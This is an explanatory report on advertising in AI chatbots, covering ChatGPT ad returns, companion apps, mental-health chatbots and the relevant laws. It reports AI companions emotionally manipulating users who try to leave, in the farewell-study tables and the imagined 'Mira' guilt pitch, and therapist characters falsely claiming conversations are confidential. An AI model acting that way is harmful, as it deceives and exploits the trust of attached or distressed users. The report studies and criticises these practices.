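| Paid search | $2.09 | 973 shops worldwide, February to August 2025 |

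ChatGPT's ads earned about twice as much per visit as paid social ads, which fits Shah's impression that they fall somewhere between social and search. But the data come from different shops, countries and years. The $0.89 also depends heavily on one advertiser, which brought in 76% of the revenue. The others could have earned as little as $0.21 per visit, less than paid social. Counting only the last click also understates revenue from social ads especially, because they often introduce people to things they buy later.

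No study has directly compared sales from ChatGPT ads with sales from banners. Multiplying the panel's click-through rate (0.73%) by the shops' conversion rate (0.37%) gives about one purchase after a click for every 37,000 views. In the trials by Gordon and colleagues, the typical Facebook campaign caused roughly one extra purchase or registration for every 22,000 views.

The ChatGPT figure includes people who would have bought anyway and leaves out those who bought without clicking, while the Facebook figure measures lift, the increase caused by the ads. The comparison therefore can't show which format works better, but it gives no sign of the large advantage we would expect if the strong claim were true.

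### Fewer free visits after the ads arrived

Kaiser and Schulze also tested whether the ads made ChatGPT less useful, by counting how often people followed its unpaid links to 1,898 online shops. Because ChatGPT was growing throughout, comparing counts from before and after the ads launched would have shown little, so they used the EU, which had no ads until two days after their data ended, as a comparison group. To account for changes at individual shops, they also measured visits from ChatGPT relative to visits from Google's unpaid results.

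Suppose a shop's free visits from ChatGPT rise by 20% in the US and 27.5% in the EU after the launch, while visits from Google stay level in both. The shop's US visits from ChatGPT then fall by 5.9% relative to those in the EU (1.20 / 1.275 = 0.941), even though both increased.

Their actual estimate over the first 13 weeks was also a fall of 5.9%, with a range from a 12.6% fall to a 1.2% rise. When they allowed for ChatGPT's faster growth in North America than in Europe, they estimated falls of between 7.2% and 8.4%, and the ranges no longer included zero. They summarize the effect as a fall of about 6% to 8%.

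This method works only if referrals in the two regions would have followed the same trend without ads. Taken together, the countries passed a test of whether their trends had matched before the launch, but four of the five groups of countries failed it when tested separately. The test is also unreliable: 49 of 100 simulated launches without ads failed it, when about five would normally fail a sound test. Referrals evidently vary between countries for reasons unrelated to ads, and this variation may also explain the estimated fall.

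Even if the fall is real, it could be because people trust ChatGPT's recommendations less, or because they click the ad card instead of a free link. The people who did follow free links were as likely to buy as before, at about 2.2%.

That rate is six times the 0.37% for visitors from the ads. The two figures cover different shops and countries, so the true ratio could be quite different. Still, a gap in this direction makes sense if people trust the assistant's recommendations much more than the ad card underneath.

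It also gives OpenAI a reason to move ads into the answer. Its ads bring in about $1 a year per free user, while the computing for each costs about $5, according to the paper's figures as reported in Rijo's *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads* (2026). OpenAI's projections for 2030 imply about $40 per free user. At current returns, it would need more than seven ads for every shopping question to cover its costs, according to TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, gli annunci rendono quasi tre volte meno di Google*. Kaiser and Schulze expect that ads inside answers would be worth more to advertisers but could also make people trust the answers less.

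## Advertising to people attached to AI companions

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer a lasting relationship with a persona instead of help with a task. Some people fear that users of these apps would be unusually easy to sell to, because they would treat a companion's product recommendation like a friend's. Warm chatbots make people more attached and slightly more reliant. But no known experiment has had a companion recommend an advertiser's product to someone attached to it, so the effect on sales is unknown.

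### How a companion might sell

Suppose the cyclist talks every evening to an AI companion called Mira. Mira remembers that the cyclist got soaked on Tuesday, asks about her cough, and says, "I hate thinking of you out in that rain. Would you try the Corvane jacket, for me?" A shopping assistant could recommend the same jacket, but it wouldn't have the trust Mira has built up over months or give the cyclist a reason to feel bad about saying no.

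HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* summarizes the argument of Julian De Freitas, a marketing professor at Harvard, that AI companions seem to need care as well as give it. Users can then feel responsible for the software's feelings.

Trust sells by changing what the cyclist believes about the jacket. Guilt can sell it without changing her beliefs at all. She buys if

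$$v - p + c > 0$$

where $v$ is what the jacket is worth to her, $p$ is its price and $c$ is what she would pay to avoid disappointing Mira. If the jacket is worth $105 to her and costs $115, she would normally pass. If $c$ is $12, she buys it and ends up $10 worse off. A "Sponsored" label might lower her trust in the tip, but it might do little about $c$, since she already knows that Mira is software and feels bad anyway. She can also escape by closing the app, so $c$ can't exceed what losing the conversation would cost her. That is why attachment matters to the argument.

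### What attachment changes

Some users are very attached to their AI companions. In one study that the HBS AI Institute describes, Replika users rated themselves closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. Users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships.

The best evidence on how this happens comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it warmer or colder. The warmer versions' replies included jokes, claims to have feelings and expressions of interest in the relationship.

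| Outcome, on a scale of 0 to 100 | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Reliance on the model | +2.7 |
| Comfort with sharing personal information | +2.5 |
| How helpful the model seemed | +0.2 (not significant) |

Of these measures, reliance is the closest to a sale because it includes acting on the model's advice. Warmth raised it only a little. The subject of the conversation had a larger effect, with people who discussed emotional and personal topics scoring 8.6 points higher on reliance than people who discussed British policy. This may be partly because a chat about policy, unlike one about a family quarrel, doesn't produce advice to act on. The scale also counts wanting to talk problems over with the model, so it doesn't measure how many people would follow a product recommendation.

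Attachment peaked with moderately warm versions, not the warmest. People found the warm versions more engaging, but that lead shrank from 11 points to 4 over twenty sessions, while sadness at the end of conversations grew. A company could therefore keep an audience that enjoys its product less than it used to.

*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) found a larger change, with perceived attachment rising 33 percentage points more among active users than in a comparison group.

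The link from attachment to buying is weaker. Michigan State University's *Why consumers connect with AI influencers* reports that people who felt a social connection with a computer-generated influencer were more likely to say they would buy what it promoted. But people who already like a product may warm to whoever promotes it. The study also measured reactions to an endorsement rather than to a months-long relationship.

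People also become attached to general-purpose chatbots. A third of the participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and most of them had used general-purpose products such as ChatGPT. Some people who are attached to a chatbot therefore probably already see ads in it, as cards below its answers.

### Stopping people from saying goodbye

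The best-known research on manipulation by AI companions is about keeping users in conversation rather than selling them things. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six apps respond when a user tries to leave. The paper calls its sample 1,200 "real farewells", but a language model played the user, exchanging four messages with the companion and then sending a goodbye from a prepared list. Two people judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

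| App | Manipulative replies | Carried ads |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No |

The average manipulation rate was 37.4% excluding Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. Advertising doesn't neatly explain the differences between apps. The two that manipulated users most carried ads, but so did Chai, which manipulated users least of the five apps other than Flourish.

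To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 participants talk for 15 minutes to a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies, and participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

| Reply to the goodbye | Time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit, 0 to 100 |
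|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Curiosity: there is "one more thing" to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint: grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer a question | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Neediness: "I exist solely for you" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

The paper's headline result is that manipulation raised engagement by up to 14 times. For curiosity, the ratio is about 16 using unrounded message counts (3.60 against 0.23) and about six using time. The most effective reply kept people for an extra 82 seconds.

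Appealing to curiosity worked best, and people didn't resent the app for it. The tactic would also be easy to turn into a sales pitch. Mira could say, "Before you go, I found something for your ride," and the cyclist would probably ask what it was, though she might not buy it.

Guilt did much worse. The needy reply kept people for the shortest time of the five manipulative ones, and feelings of guilt didn't explain the effect of any of them. There was some sign of social obligation, though. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply. Three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% answered politely, rising to 54% after the needy reply. One participant reassured Jessie, "You take care of yourself too". But this politeness doesn't show that people would feel obliged to buy the $115 Corvane jacket.

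These experiments can't show that attachment makes people easier to manipulate, because all the participants had only just started talking to Jessie. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the curiosity reply worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation, so it seems to work without a relationship. De Freitas and colleagues think guilt might work better after much longer or more intimate conversations, which is plausible but untested. In an interview in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas compares the worst companions to a needy or abusive partner, and people do stay in such relationships.

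### Watching ads beside a companion

The closest thing to a test with real ads is a study by Jeon, Ryoo and colleagues (2025), *How Small Talk and Co-Viewing with AI Companions Boost Advertising Effectiveness*, in which people watched TV commercials with a voice-based companion. According to MediaCat's *People prefer TV ads when watching with AI*, 70 participants made small talk for one or three minutes with either an Amazon Alexa device or a graduate assistant, then watched some American football and three food ads together.

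People who had talked with Alexa for longer found the ads less irritating and showed more physical arousal, measured through the skin. The length of the conversation made no difference for people who talked with the human. Jeon and colleagues conclude that longer contact makes the device seem more human, which softens people's attitudes to the ads and raises their intention to buy.

This is mild support for the idea that a relationship with an assistant can make people respond better to an ad. But the 70 people were split between four conditions, leaving about 17 in each, too few to reliably detect a difference smaller than roughly one standard deviation. Three minutes of talk about films is hardly an attachment, and nobody bought anything. Alexa was in the room but didn't recommend the Oreos or the pizza.

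Salvi and colleagues tested a chatbot that got 61% of people to choose a sponsored book, even though they had no relationship with it, so a chatbot can strongly steer people who aren't attached to it. To find out whether attachment increases the effect, researchers could combine that bookshop experiment with the trial by Kirk and colleagues. People would spend four weeks with a warm or a cold model, which would then promote sponsored books. If 60% followed the cold model's advice and 70% followed the warm one's, about 350 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference.

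### How companion apps make money

These apps earn money from subscriptions, one-off purchases and ads. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) cites estimates that users spent $82 million on companion apps in the first half of 2025. A year later, romantic and adult apps alone took in $162.8 million in six months. Character.AI is free to use and offers a subscription for $9.99 a month.

Fewer than 5% of companion users subscribe, according to research by the ad-quality firm Deepsee.io that Rijo cites. If 5% pay $9.99 a month, an app earns about 50 cents a month per user. To double that with ads, it would need about 53 cents a month from each user who doesn't pay. At $3 per thousand banner views, that takes 175 views a month, or about six a day. People who talk to a companion every evening could easily see that many, so apps have a strong incentive to run ads.

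Some apps sell the relationship itself. *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (Figueroa, 2026) describes what the legal scholar Claire Boine experienced when she tried Replika. Although she had set the app to friendship mode, within three minutes and sixteen messages the companion said it missed her and offered a selfie. The picture was suggestive and blurred, and she had to subscribe to see it clearly. Figueroa also mentions a man who spent $10,000 on purchases for a virtual girlfriend. These cases suggest that a companion app can sell some of its users more of the companion, but they don't show that it could sell them unrelated products.

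Outside advertisers can already buy ads in generative AI apps. Kontext, a company that places these ads, raised $10 million in April 2025. PubMatic began connecting automated ad buyers to that ad space that December, and Taboola opened a similar service to outside chatbot developers in June 2026. These networks serve chatbots in general. Figueroa writes that companion apps have not yet fully or explicitly built conversational ads into their business. Companion apps therefore seem to carry mostly separate ads rather than recommendations in the persona's own voice.

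### Figueroa's case for separating companionship from commerce

Mauricio Figueroa, a law scholar at Durham University in England, wants the law to keep companionship and advertising apart before such ads become normal. He starts from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea that every social setting has its own expectations about how information shared there may be used. Someone confiding in a companion expects care rather than a sales pitch. An ad in the companion's voice lacks the signs that normally help people recognize a pitch, such as a change of speaker or tone. Figueroa imagines a companion that sympathizes with a user who admits to feeling ugly, then suggests a beauty product. He also imagines a chatbot that imitates a dead relative and suggests things to buy in the relative's memory.

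He argues that users are harmed because they can no longer tell which kind of conversation they are having, as well as by the money they lose, which may be trivial on any one purchase.

Figueroa points out that existing laws already protect such boundaries. A 2010 US statute restricts companies from signing online shoppers up with a different seller just after they have paid. In 1997, the FTC objected to Joe Camel, a cartoon character used to advertise cigarettes. Under Article 7 of the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a company misleads consumers if it hides its commercial intent and this is likely to lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. Figueroa prefers these consumer rules to the EU's AI Act, which requires a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI but not that it is selling something. He thinks the FTC could write a new rule for the United States under its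 existing powers.

Figueroa's argument is strongest against hidden ads, since Article 7 clearly covers a companion that presents a paid tip as concern for the user. But his proposal seems to go further than its legal basis. He begins by calling for a ban on undisclosed promotion and ends by asking legislators to keep all advertising out of the dialogue. If Mira says, "Corvane pays for me to mention this," she has disclosed the commercial intent, and a ban would need another justification. The difficulty of refusing her could provide one, since disclosure doesn't remove it, but this part of the case has the least evidence.

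### Why companies might hold back

A company has more to lose by annoying subscribers than it can earn by showing them ads. Suppose a subscriber paying $9.99 a month would have stayed for another ten months, and so is worth about $100. If a pitch drives away one subscriber in a hundred, it costs the company about $1 for each person who hears it. Even at ChatGPT's price of $60 per thousand views, the company earns only 6 cents per view. This protects subscribers, but most users don't pay, and the company loses little if one of them leaves.

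A clumsy pitch could also spoil the illusion of friendship. In the goodbye experiments, needy and coercive replies made people much more inclined to quit, and a companion that keeps mentioning a product might have the same effect. The curiosity reply did not have that effect, though, and an ad that sounded like a friend's tip might not either. Users' annoyance may therefore protect them less from skilful ads than from clumsy ones.

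Advertisers have their own reasons to avoid AI companions. EMARKETER's *AI companions present big potential—but bigger risks—to advertisers* describes companions as a "high-trust" setting but advises against investing until the apps add age checks and safety systems. It cites an FTC investigation and a lawsuit against Character.AI over a young user's suicide. Its evidence that the ads might work comes from Microsoft Copilot, which isn't a companion.

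Advertisers may also struggle to know where their ads appear. One "girlfriend" app identified itself to ad systems as a QR-code scanner. Deepsee.io found that 60% of 4,346 companion apps had age ratings that made them accessible to minors. Careful brands might therefore avoid companion apps altogether, leaving them to advertisers who care less about where their ads appear.

### What the new companion laws cover

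California and New York have laws on companion chatbots, and both laws define these chatbots by what they do rather than how companies market them. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. New York's law, in force since November 2025, covers systems that remember users, ask unprompted questions about their emotions and keep up a personal dialogue. Both exempt customer-service bots.

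These laws mainly address suicide, self-harm and people mistaking the software for a human. Figueroa says neither covers conversational advertising. A companion in California that recommends a sponsor's jacket is therefore subject to the general law on deceptive ads, but not to any special rule for users who are attached to it.

According to JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from a Virginia legislative commission, 16 states passed chatbot laws in the first seven months of 2026. Many of these laws limit unpredictable rewards and manipulative design, but only for minors. In Congress, the House has passed a bill that would ban using minors' data for targeted advertising.

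JCOTS recommends that Virginia also protect adults by banning manipulative designs that make it harder to leave a chat than to stay. Such a ban would probably stop Mira from delaying the cyclist's goodbye to bring up a jacket, but she could still recommend the jacket in the middle of the conversation.

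## Mental-health chatbots and ads aimed at emotional states

An ad can reach someone at a vulnerable moment whether or not they feel attached to the chatbot showing it. Emotional-state targeting means choosing or timing ads based on a person's inferred mood or distress. Online therapy companies have sent client information to advertising platforms, and ads have appeared beside health questions in at least one chatbot. But neither is evidence that a chatbot company has picked ads for people because they were distressed, or that doing so would increase sales.

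### How many people confide in chatbots

A mental-health chatbot is one that a company offers, or a person uses, for emotional support or therapy-like conversation. This includes ChatGPT and other general assistants when people use them for that purpose.

One in ten American adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice, according to a Pew survey cited in the Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026). In a poll reported in KFF Health News' *Your New Therapist*, about three in ten people aged 18 to 29 had asked a chatbot for mental or emotional health advice in the past year. Nearly 60% of the adults who had used one for mental health didn't follow up with a human professional.

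Tom Insel, a former head of the US National Institute of Mental Health, told KFF Health News that, according to OpenAI engineers, 5% to 10% of ChatGPT users rely on it for mental-health support. ChatGPT had about 800 million users at the time, so that would be 40 to 80 million people. *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026) cites a British figure of one in three, which appears to come from Kirk and colleagues' trial and also counts use for companionship.

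Two published figures for ChatGPT users in serious distress differ widely, probably because they measure different things. Gross and van Kolfschooten write in *Advertising to the distressed* that more than a million users discuss issues such as depression, psychosis and suicidal thoughts. KFF Health News attributes to Sam Altman an estimate that up to 1,500 people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Altman's number seems to be his rough guess at how many of the people who die by suicide each week had talked to ChatGPT.

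### From a sleepless night to a supplement ad

Gross and van Kolfschooten warn that someone who discusses insomnia or anxiety with an assistant may later see ads for sleep supplements or expensive therapy apps. They present this as a possibility, not as a case they found.

| Step | In his case | Status |
|---|---|---|
| He discloses something | He mentions the insomnia, the divorce and feeling useless | Documented: people tell chatbots such things |
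| A system draws an inference | It concludes that he is sleepless and low | Models can do this; using it to sell is feared |
| Another company receives it | An ad network gets the inference or part of the chat | Documented for online therapy companies, feared for chats |
| An ad matches the subject | He sees a sleep supplement | Documented for health questions |
| An ad matches his mood | It arrives at 2 a.m. and promises he'll stop letting people down | Feared |
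| He buys because he is distressed | He pays $40 for pills he would have ignored in a better week | Unknown |

In the ChatGPT histories that Zaman and Garimella collected, about 4% of messages revealed something about the user's mood, personality or state of mind.

Gross and van Kolfschooten fear that, in the second step, a system could give the man a label such as "stress reactor" or "easily deflated". Advertisers had labels like these before they had chatbots. In 2023, journalists published a list of some 650,000 audience segments from Xandr, an ad marketplace that Microsoft owned. The segments, which didn't come from conversations with an AI, included people prone to depression.

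On the third step, Gross and van Kolfschooten quote four privacy policies to show that chatbot companies share data with advertisers, but the quotations do not establish this. The ChatGPT quotation lists service providers, such as hosting and shopping companies, but not advertisers. The Character.AI quotation mentions tailored advertising, but a policy only shows what a company reserves the right to do.

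The supplement maker may not need to receive anything. If the chatbot company chooses the ads itself, as OpenAI does, it can select ads based on the man's words without sharing those words with advertisers.

Smaller apps are more concerning. KFF Health News found about 45 AI therapy apps in Apple's App Store in March 2026. Several were labeled in the store as not sharing data with advertisers, although their privacy policies described doing so. Two of the companies said the policies were mistakes and promised to change them. One founder said an investor had advised him not to rule out ads, because the data was the most valuable thing about such an app.

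False assurances of confidentiality could also lead people to disclose more. Hengesbach and Winters tested five popular "therapist" characters on Character.AI, and all five claimed the conversation was confidential, although the company's terms let it share user data with third parties.

### What therapy companies gave to advertisers

The best-documented transfers of mental-health data involve companies that connect people with human counsellors or doctors. BetterHelp, an online counselling service, asked new customers whether they had experienced depression or suicidal thoughts and whether they took medication, and promised to keep the answers private. According to the FTC, it then gave customers' email addresses, IP addresses and questionnaire information to Facebook, Snapchat, Pinterest and the ad company Criteo.

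BetterHelp shared customer data with advertisers and social media companies between 2013 and 2020, according to TechRadar's *BetterHelp banned from sharing customer data with advertisers, social media giants*. In 2017 and 2018 alone, it uploaded more than 7 million email addresses to Facebook, which matched 4 million of them to accounts.

BetterHelp used the data to advertise itself. It told Facebook which people had been in therapy before and had Facebook find others like them. The FTC says this helped bring in tens of thousands of paying customers and millions of dollars, but nobody measured how many of those customers would have signed up without the ads. The targeting relied on resemblance to past clients rather than on anyone's mood that day.

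The FTC's final order in 2023 required BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million in partial refunds to people who had paid for counselling between August 2017 and December 2020, and banned it from sharing health data for advertising. Fortune (2023) reported that BetterHelp settled without admitting wrongdoing and called its conduct standard practice in the industry. If that was true, the case is more worrying, because other companies were doing the same.

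Later cases suggest that it was at least partly true. Cerebral, which offers counselling and prescriptions for conditions such as anxiety and depression, used tracking tools that sent data on nearly 3.2 million people to companies including LinkedIn, Snapchat and TikTok, according to the FTC. The data included names and medical histories. The Markup (2024) describes how a pixel, a small piece of tracking code, sent answers from a mental-health survey to Meta. In its *Notice to Consumers*, Cerebral admits that it shared information without permission between October 2019 and March 2023.

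Cerebral agreed in 2024 to pay more than $7 million, of which about $5.1 million was for refunds over its cancellation practices. The penalty was $10 million, but the company had to pay only $2 million because it couldn't afford the rest. The $2 million comes to about 63 cents for each person whose data it shared.

The FTC also acted in 2024 against Monument, an alcohol-treatment service, over data that went to Meta and Google, as HealthITSecurity reported. In July 2026 the FTC sued Hims & Hers, which sells treatments online for conditions including hair loss, weight loss and mental health, for allegedly sharing health information with advertising platforms. The company says its privacy policy lets customers choose how it uses their data and that the FTC ignored evidence, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FTC sues Hims & Hers over health data sharing, billing practices*. Five more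 states joined the suit in November, the FTC (2026) announced. No court has ruled on these allegations.

None of these companies was accused of advertising based on chats with an AI. But the cases show that companies have passed sensitive data to advertisers after promising to keep it private, so a chatbot company's promise alone is limited protection.

### Facebook's document on teenagers' moods

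The best-known evidence of interest in targeting ads by emotional state is a leaked document that the newspaper The Australian reported on in May 2017. Facebook staff in Australia had prepared it for an advertiser. It described how Facebook could tell when young people felt "stressed", "defeated", "anxious" or "useless", and when they might need a confidence boost. The document covered about 6.4 million school students, university students and young workers in Australia and New Zealand.

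Facebook called the report misleading. It said it had no tools for targeting people by emotional state, that the analysis used anonymous, aggregated data, and that nobody had used the analysis to target ads. It conceded that the research hadn't gone through its usual review.

The document therefore shows that some Facebook staff expected teenagers' moods to interest an advertiser, not that an advertiser used them. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, told a US Senate subcommittee in 2025 that the company had helped advertisers reach teenagers when they felt low, for instance by showing beauty ads to girls who had deleted a selfie. Meta denied this. Even if true, her account doesn't show whether the ads sold more than they would have at other times.

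### An ad network for chatbots

The Capitol Forum's *Thrad* (2026) describes a startup that sells ad space in other companies' chatbots. A case study on Thrad's website claimed that ads for Hims & Hers appeared when people asked a chatbot about weight loss, hair loss or sexual health. Thrad said it could distinguish people with a "personal concern" from those who were only curious, and would then show the ad at a "natural pause", once someone had an answer and was wondering what to do next.

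Hims & Hers denied having any agreement with Thrad, and the case study disappeared from Thrad's website after The Capitol Forum contacted the company. The case study is evidence of what Thrad hoped to sell, but not that a campaign ran. Thrad's claim of click-through rates of up to 15% also calls for caution because that is about twenty times the US rate for ChatGPT's ads.

The reporters also set up a test campaign on Thrad's system, which appeared to let them bid on particular prompts. One prompt it suggested was "I've been feeling less confident in the bedroom lately". This is closer to emotional-state targeting than anything in the FTC's cases, because the advertiser would be bidding on a user's disclosure of how they feel, not just on a topic.

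Thrad had a partnership with DeepAI, which runs a free chatbot. When a reporter posed as an overweight 12-year-old girl who wanted weight-loss medication, the chatbot suggested talking to a healthcare professional and a trusted adult. It then displayed an ad for a $13.99 hypnotherapy course aimed at people over 50. It isn't clear whether Thrad supplied the ad. The mismatch suggests that the system that chose the ad matched it to the subject of the conversation, and either had little information about the user or gave it little weight.

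### How far OpenAI's exclusion goes

As described earlier, OpenAI first kept ads away from health and mental health altogether, but now does so only for conversations about particular people's sensitive conditions or serious distress. On a plain reading, the change makes a large difference to the man with insomnia:

| What he types | February 2026 rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Which foods contain magnesium? | Probably no ads | Ads allowed |
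| What causes insomnia? | No ads | Ads probably allowed |
| I've barely slept since my divorce | No ads | Unclear |
| I haven't slept for days and can't see the point of going on | No ads | No ads |

An ad beside a health question in ChatGPT wouldn't prove that OpenAI had broken its current rule. Health and mental health are different categories, and the rule allows ads with some questions in each. The DeepAI test doesn't prove that either, because it involved another company's chatbot.

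To check the rule, researchers would have to send ChatGPT many messages like the last two in the table and count the ads separately for each kind. If 300 messages showing clear distress produced no ads, the true rate of ads on such messages could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, if 40 million people each had one such conversation a week with one ad opportunity in it, they would see 400,000 ads a week.

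To keep ads away from distressed people, OpenAI's system has to recognize distress. The company could technically use the same signal to choose ads, but its policy prevents this.

A conversation that shows no ads may still affect later ones. If the man has left personalization on, he could in principle see a supplement ad the next day when he asks about something else, unless OpenAI also keeps the earlier chat out of its targeting. Meta's list of excluded subjects doesn't include mood, so Meta might use a chat about loneliness to target ads.

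### Does distress make people easier to sell to?

Distress could raise sales by creating a need, as insomnia does for products that promise sleep. An ad that works for this reason works the same way as any other relevant ad. The greater fear is that distress weakens people's judgment, so that they pay more or think less carefully than they normally would. But distress could also leave them with no interest in buying anything.

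Some laboratory results support the fear. In a 2008 experiment by Cynthia Cryder, Jennifer Lerner and colleagues, people who had watched a sad film clip offered an average of $2.11 for a water bottle, while those who had watched a neutral clip offered $0.56. But the experiment had only about 30 participants. In 2013, Lerner and two colleagues found that sad people would accept 13% to 34% less money to avoid a three-month wait for payment. Such impatience could help sellers of quick relief.

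Other research suggests that low moods make ads less effective. Marvin Goldberg and Gerald Gorn found in 1987 that people responded better to commercials during a happy television programme than during a sad one. In 2017, Chenxi Li, Xueming Luo and colleagues analysed data on millions of phone users and found that people bought more in response to promotions on sunny days and less on rainy ones. Weather is only a rough proxy for mood, but the data covered actual purchases. Losing interest in things is also a main symptom of depression, so severely depressed people may respond to few ads of any kind.

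These results don't support a clear prediction for the man with insomnia. A few minutes of sadness after a film clip may affect spending differently from months of poor sleep, and none of the four studies had software infer a person's mood and choose an ad to fit it. The virtual-reality experiment by Wei and colleagues came closer, but it measured opinions, not purchases. Neither the FTC's cases nor the reporting on Thrad compares sales to distressed people with sales to anyone else.

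A direct test would randomly assign people to see an ad either when they seem distressed or at a calmer time, and record what they buy. This test would be hard to justify ethically for the products that worry people most.

Ads could also do more harm to distressed people than to others, even if distressed people are no more likely to buy. Someone who buys a $40 supplement that does nothing loses the money and perhaps several weeks in which they could have had effective treatment, while a cyclist who buys the wrong jacket can return it.

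### The case for some ads

An ad could also lead the man to an effective treatment. Medical guidelines recommend a form of cognitive behavioural therapy as the first treatment for long-term insomnia, but many people have never heard of it. An ad for a good online course in this therapy could help him more than a general answer about sleep habits.

Ads could also pay for support that people can't otherwise afford. Hengesbach and Winters cite an estimate of 1,600 Americans with anxiety or depression for every available provider. KFF Health News found an AI therapy app that charged $690 a year, while human therapy can cost hundreds of dollars an hour without insurance. In its poll, uninsured adults were about twice as likely as insured adults to report using AI tools. Banning ads could take free support away from some of these people, although the evidence that therapy chatbots work is thin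 and contradictory.

The problem with the first argument is that an auction tends to favour whoever earns the most from a customer. A supplement maker that earns $40 in profit from each new customer, and makes a sale on 3% of clicks, can afford to bid $1.20 a click. A charity clinic that loses money on every patient can't afford to bid. A system that gave enough weight to usefulness could correct for this, but the platform would have to turn down the supplement maker's money. An assistant can also recommend a clinic or a crisis line without being paid, and OpenAI says ChatGPT refers people to the US suicide hotline.

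The second argument is weaker for ChatGPT than for a therapy app. OpenAI can keep ads out of conversations with distressed users and still pay for those conversations by showing ads for jackets and software in others. A free therapy app has few other conversations to put ads in, so it may have to choose between ads, subscriptions and an outside funder. Tim Rubin, the founder whose investor wanted to keep the option of running ads, told KFF Health News that subscriptions are much better.

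Ads might also make the support less useful. Mario Trujillo, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told The Capitol Forum that people can't chat honestly with a tool they don't trust. If the man leaves out the divorce because he expects someone to sell him something, he will get worse advice about his sleep.

### What US law covers

Utah's HB 452, signed in March 2025, addresses this problem most directly. With some exceptions, it bars suppliers of mental-health chatbots from selling or sharing users' identifiable health information or messages. It also bars them from using a user's messages to decide whether to show that user an ad, unless the ad is for the chatbot itself. Other ads must be clearly labeled. The law still allows a chatbot to recommend seeing a licensed professional.

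The exception for the chatbot's own ads is significant. BetterHelp used its data to advertise itself, and a Utah therapy app could still use the man's insomnia to sell him its premium plan.

The law also covers only chatbots that a company presents as able to provide therapy or treat mental-health conditions, or that a reasonable person would believe could do so. ChatGPT probably falls outside that definition most of the time, even though many people confide in general assistants.

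Nevada, Illinois and California have since passed laws against describing chatbots as therapists, but these mainly restrict what companies claim about their products, not the ads they show. Some states' privacy laws do more to limit the ads. Maryland has banned the sale of sensitive data, including mental-health data, since October 2025, and Washington, Nevada and Connecticut have strict consent rules for health data. Alan Friel, a privacy lawyer, told The Capitol Forum that passing data through the ad industry usually counts as a sale. In Maryland, a chatbot company that sent an ad network someone's messages about depression would then be breaking the law, but one that chose the ad itself and passed nothing on might not be.

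Federal privacy law has large gaps. The main health-privacy law, HIPAA, covers organizations such as hospitals and insurers, so it applies to a chatbot only if one of them uses it to handle patients' information. The United States has no general privacy law, as the Congressional Research Service notes. The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair conduct, but its cases against therapy companies relied heavily on promises the companies had broken, so a company that openly told people it used their chats for advertising would be harder to pursue.

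### What EU law covers

EU data-protection law treats health information as a special category that companies generally can't use for advertising without explicit consent. The EU's highest court has interpreted this category to include information that reveals someone's health indirectly. The Digital Services Act also bans online platforms from showing ads based on profiling with such data, even if the user consents. But this ban, in Article 26, may not apply to ChatGPT, as explained earlier.

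The EU's AI Act bans systems that cause significant harm by exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. That might cover an ad system that exploited people with severe depression, but proving significant harm from a $40 purchase would be difficult. The act's emotion-recognition rules apply to systems that use biometric data, such as faces and voices, but not to typed messages.

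Gross and van Kolfschooten say that none of these laws directly addresses ads based on emotional disclosures to a chatbot. This understates the protection for health data, but it is fair for disclosures about mood. EU law clearly treats the man's message as health data if he writes that he has depression, but it may not if he writes that he has felt useless since the divorce, even though an advertiser could use either message.
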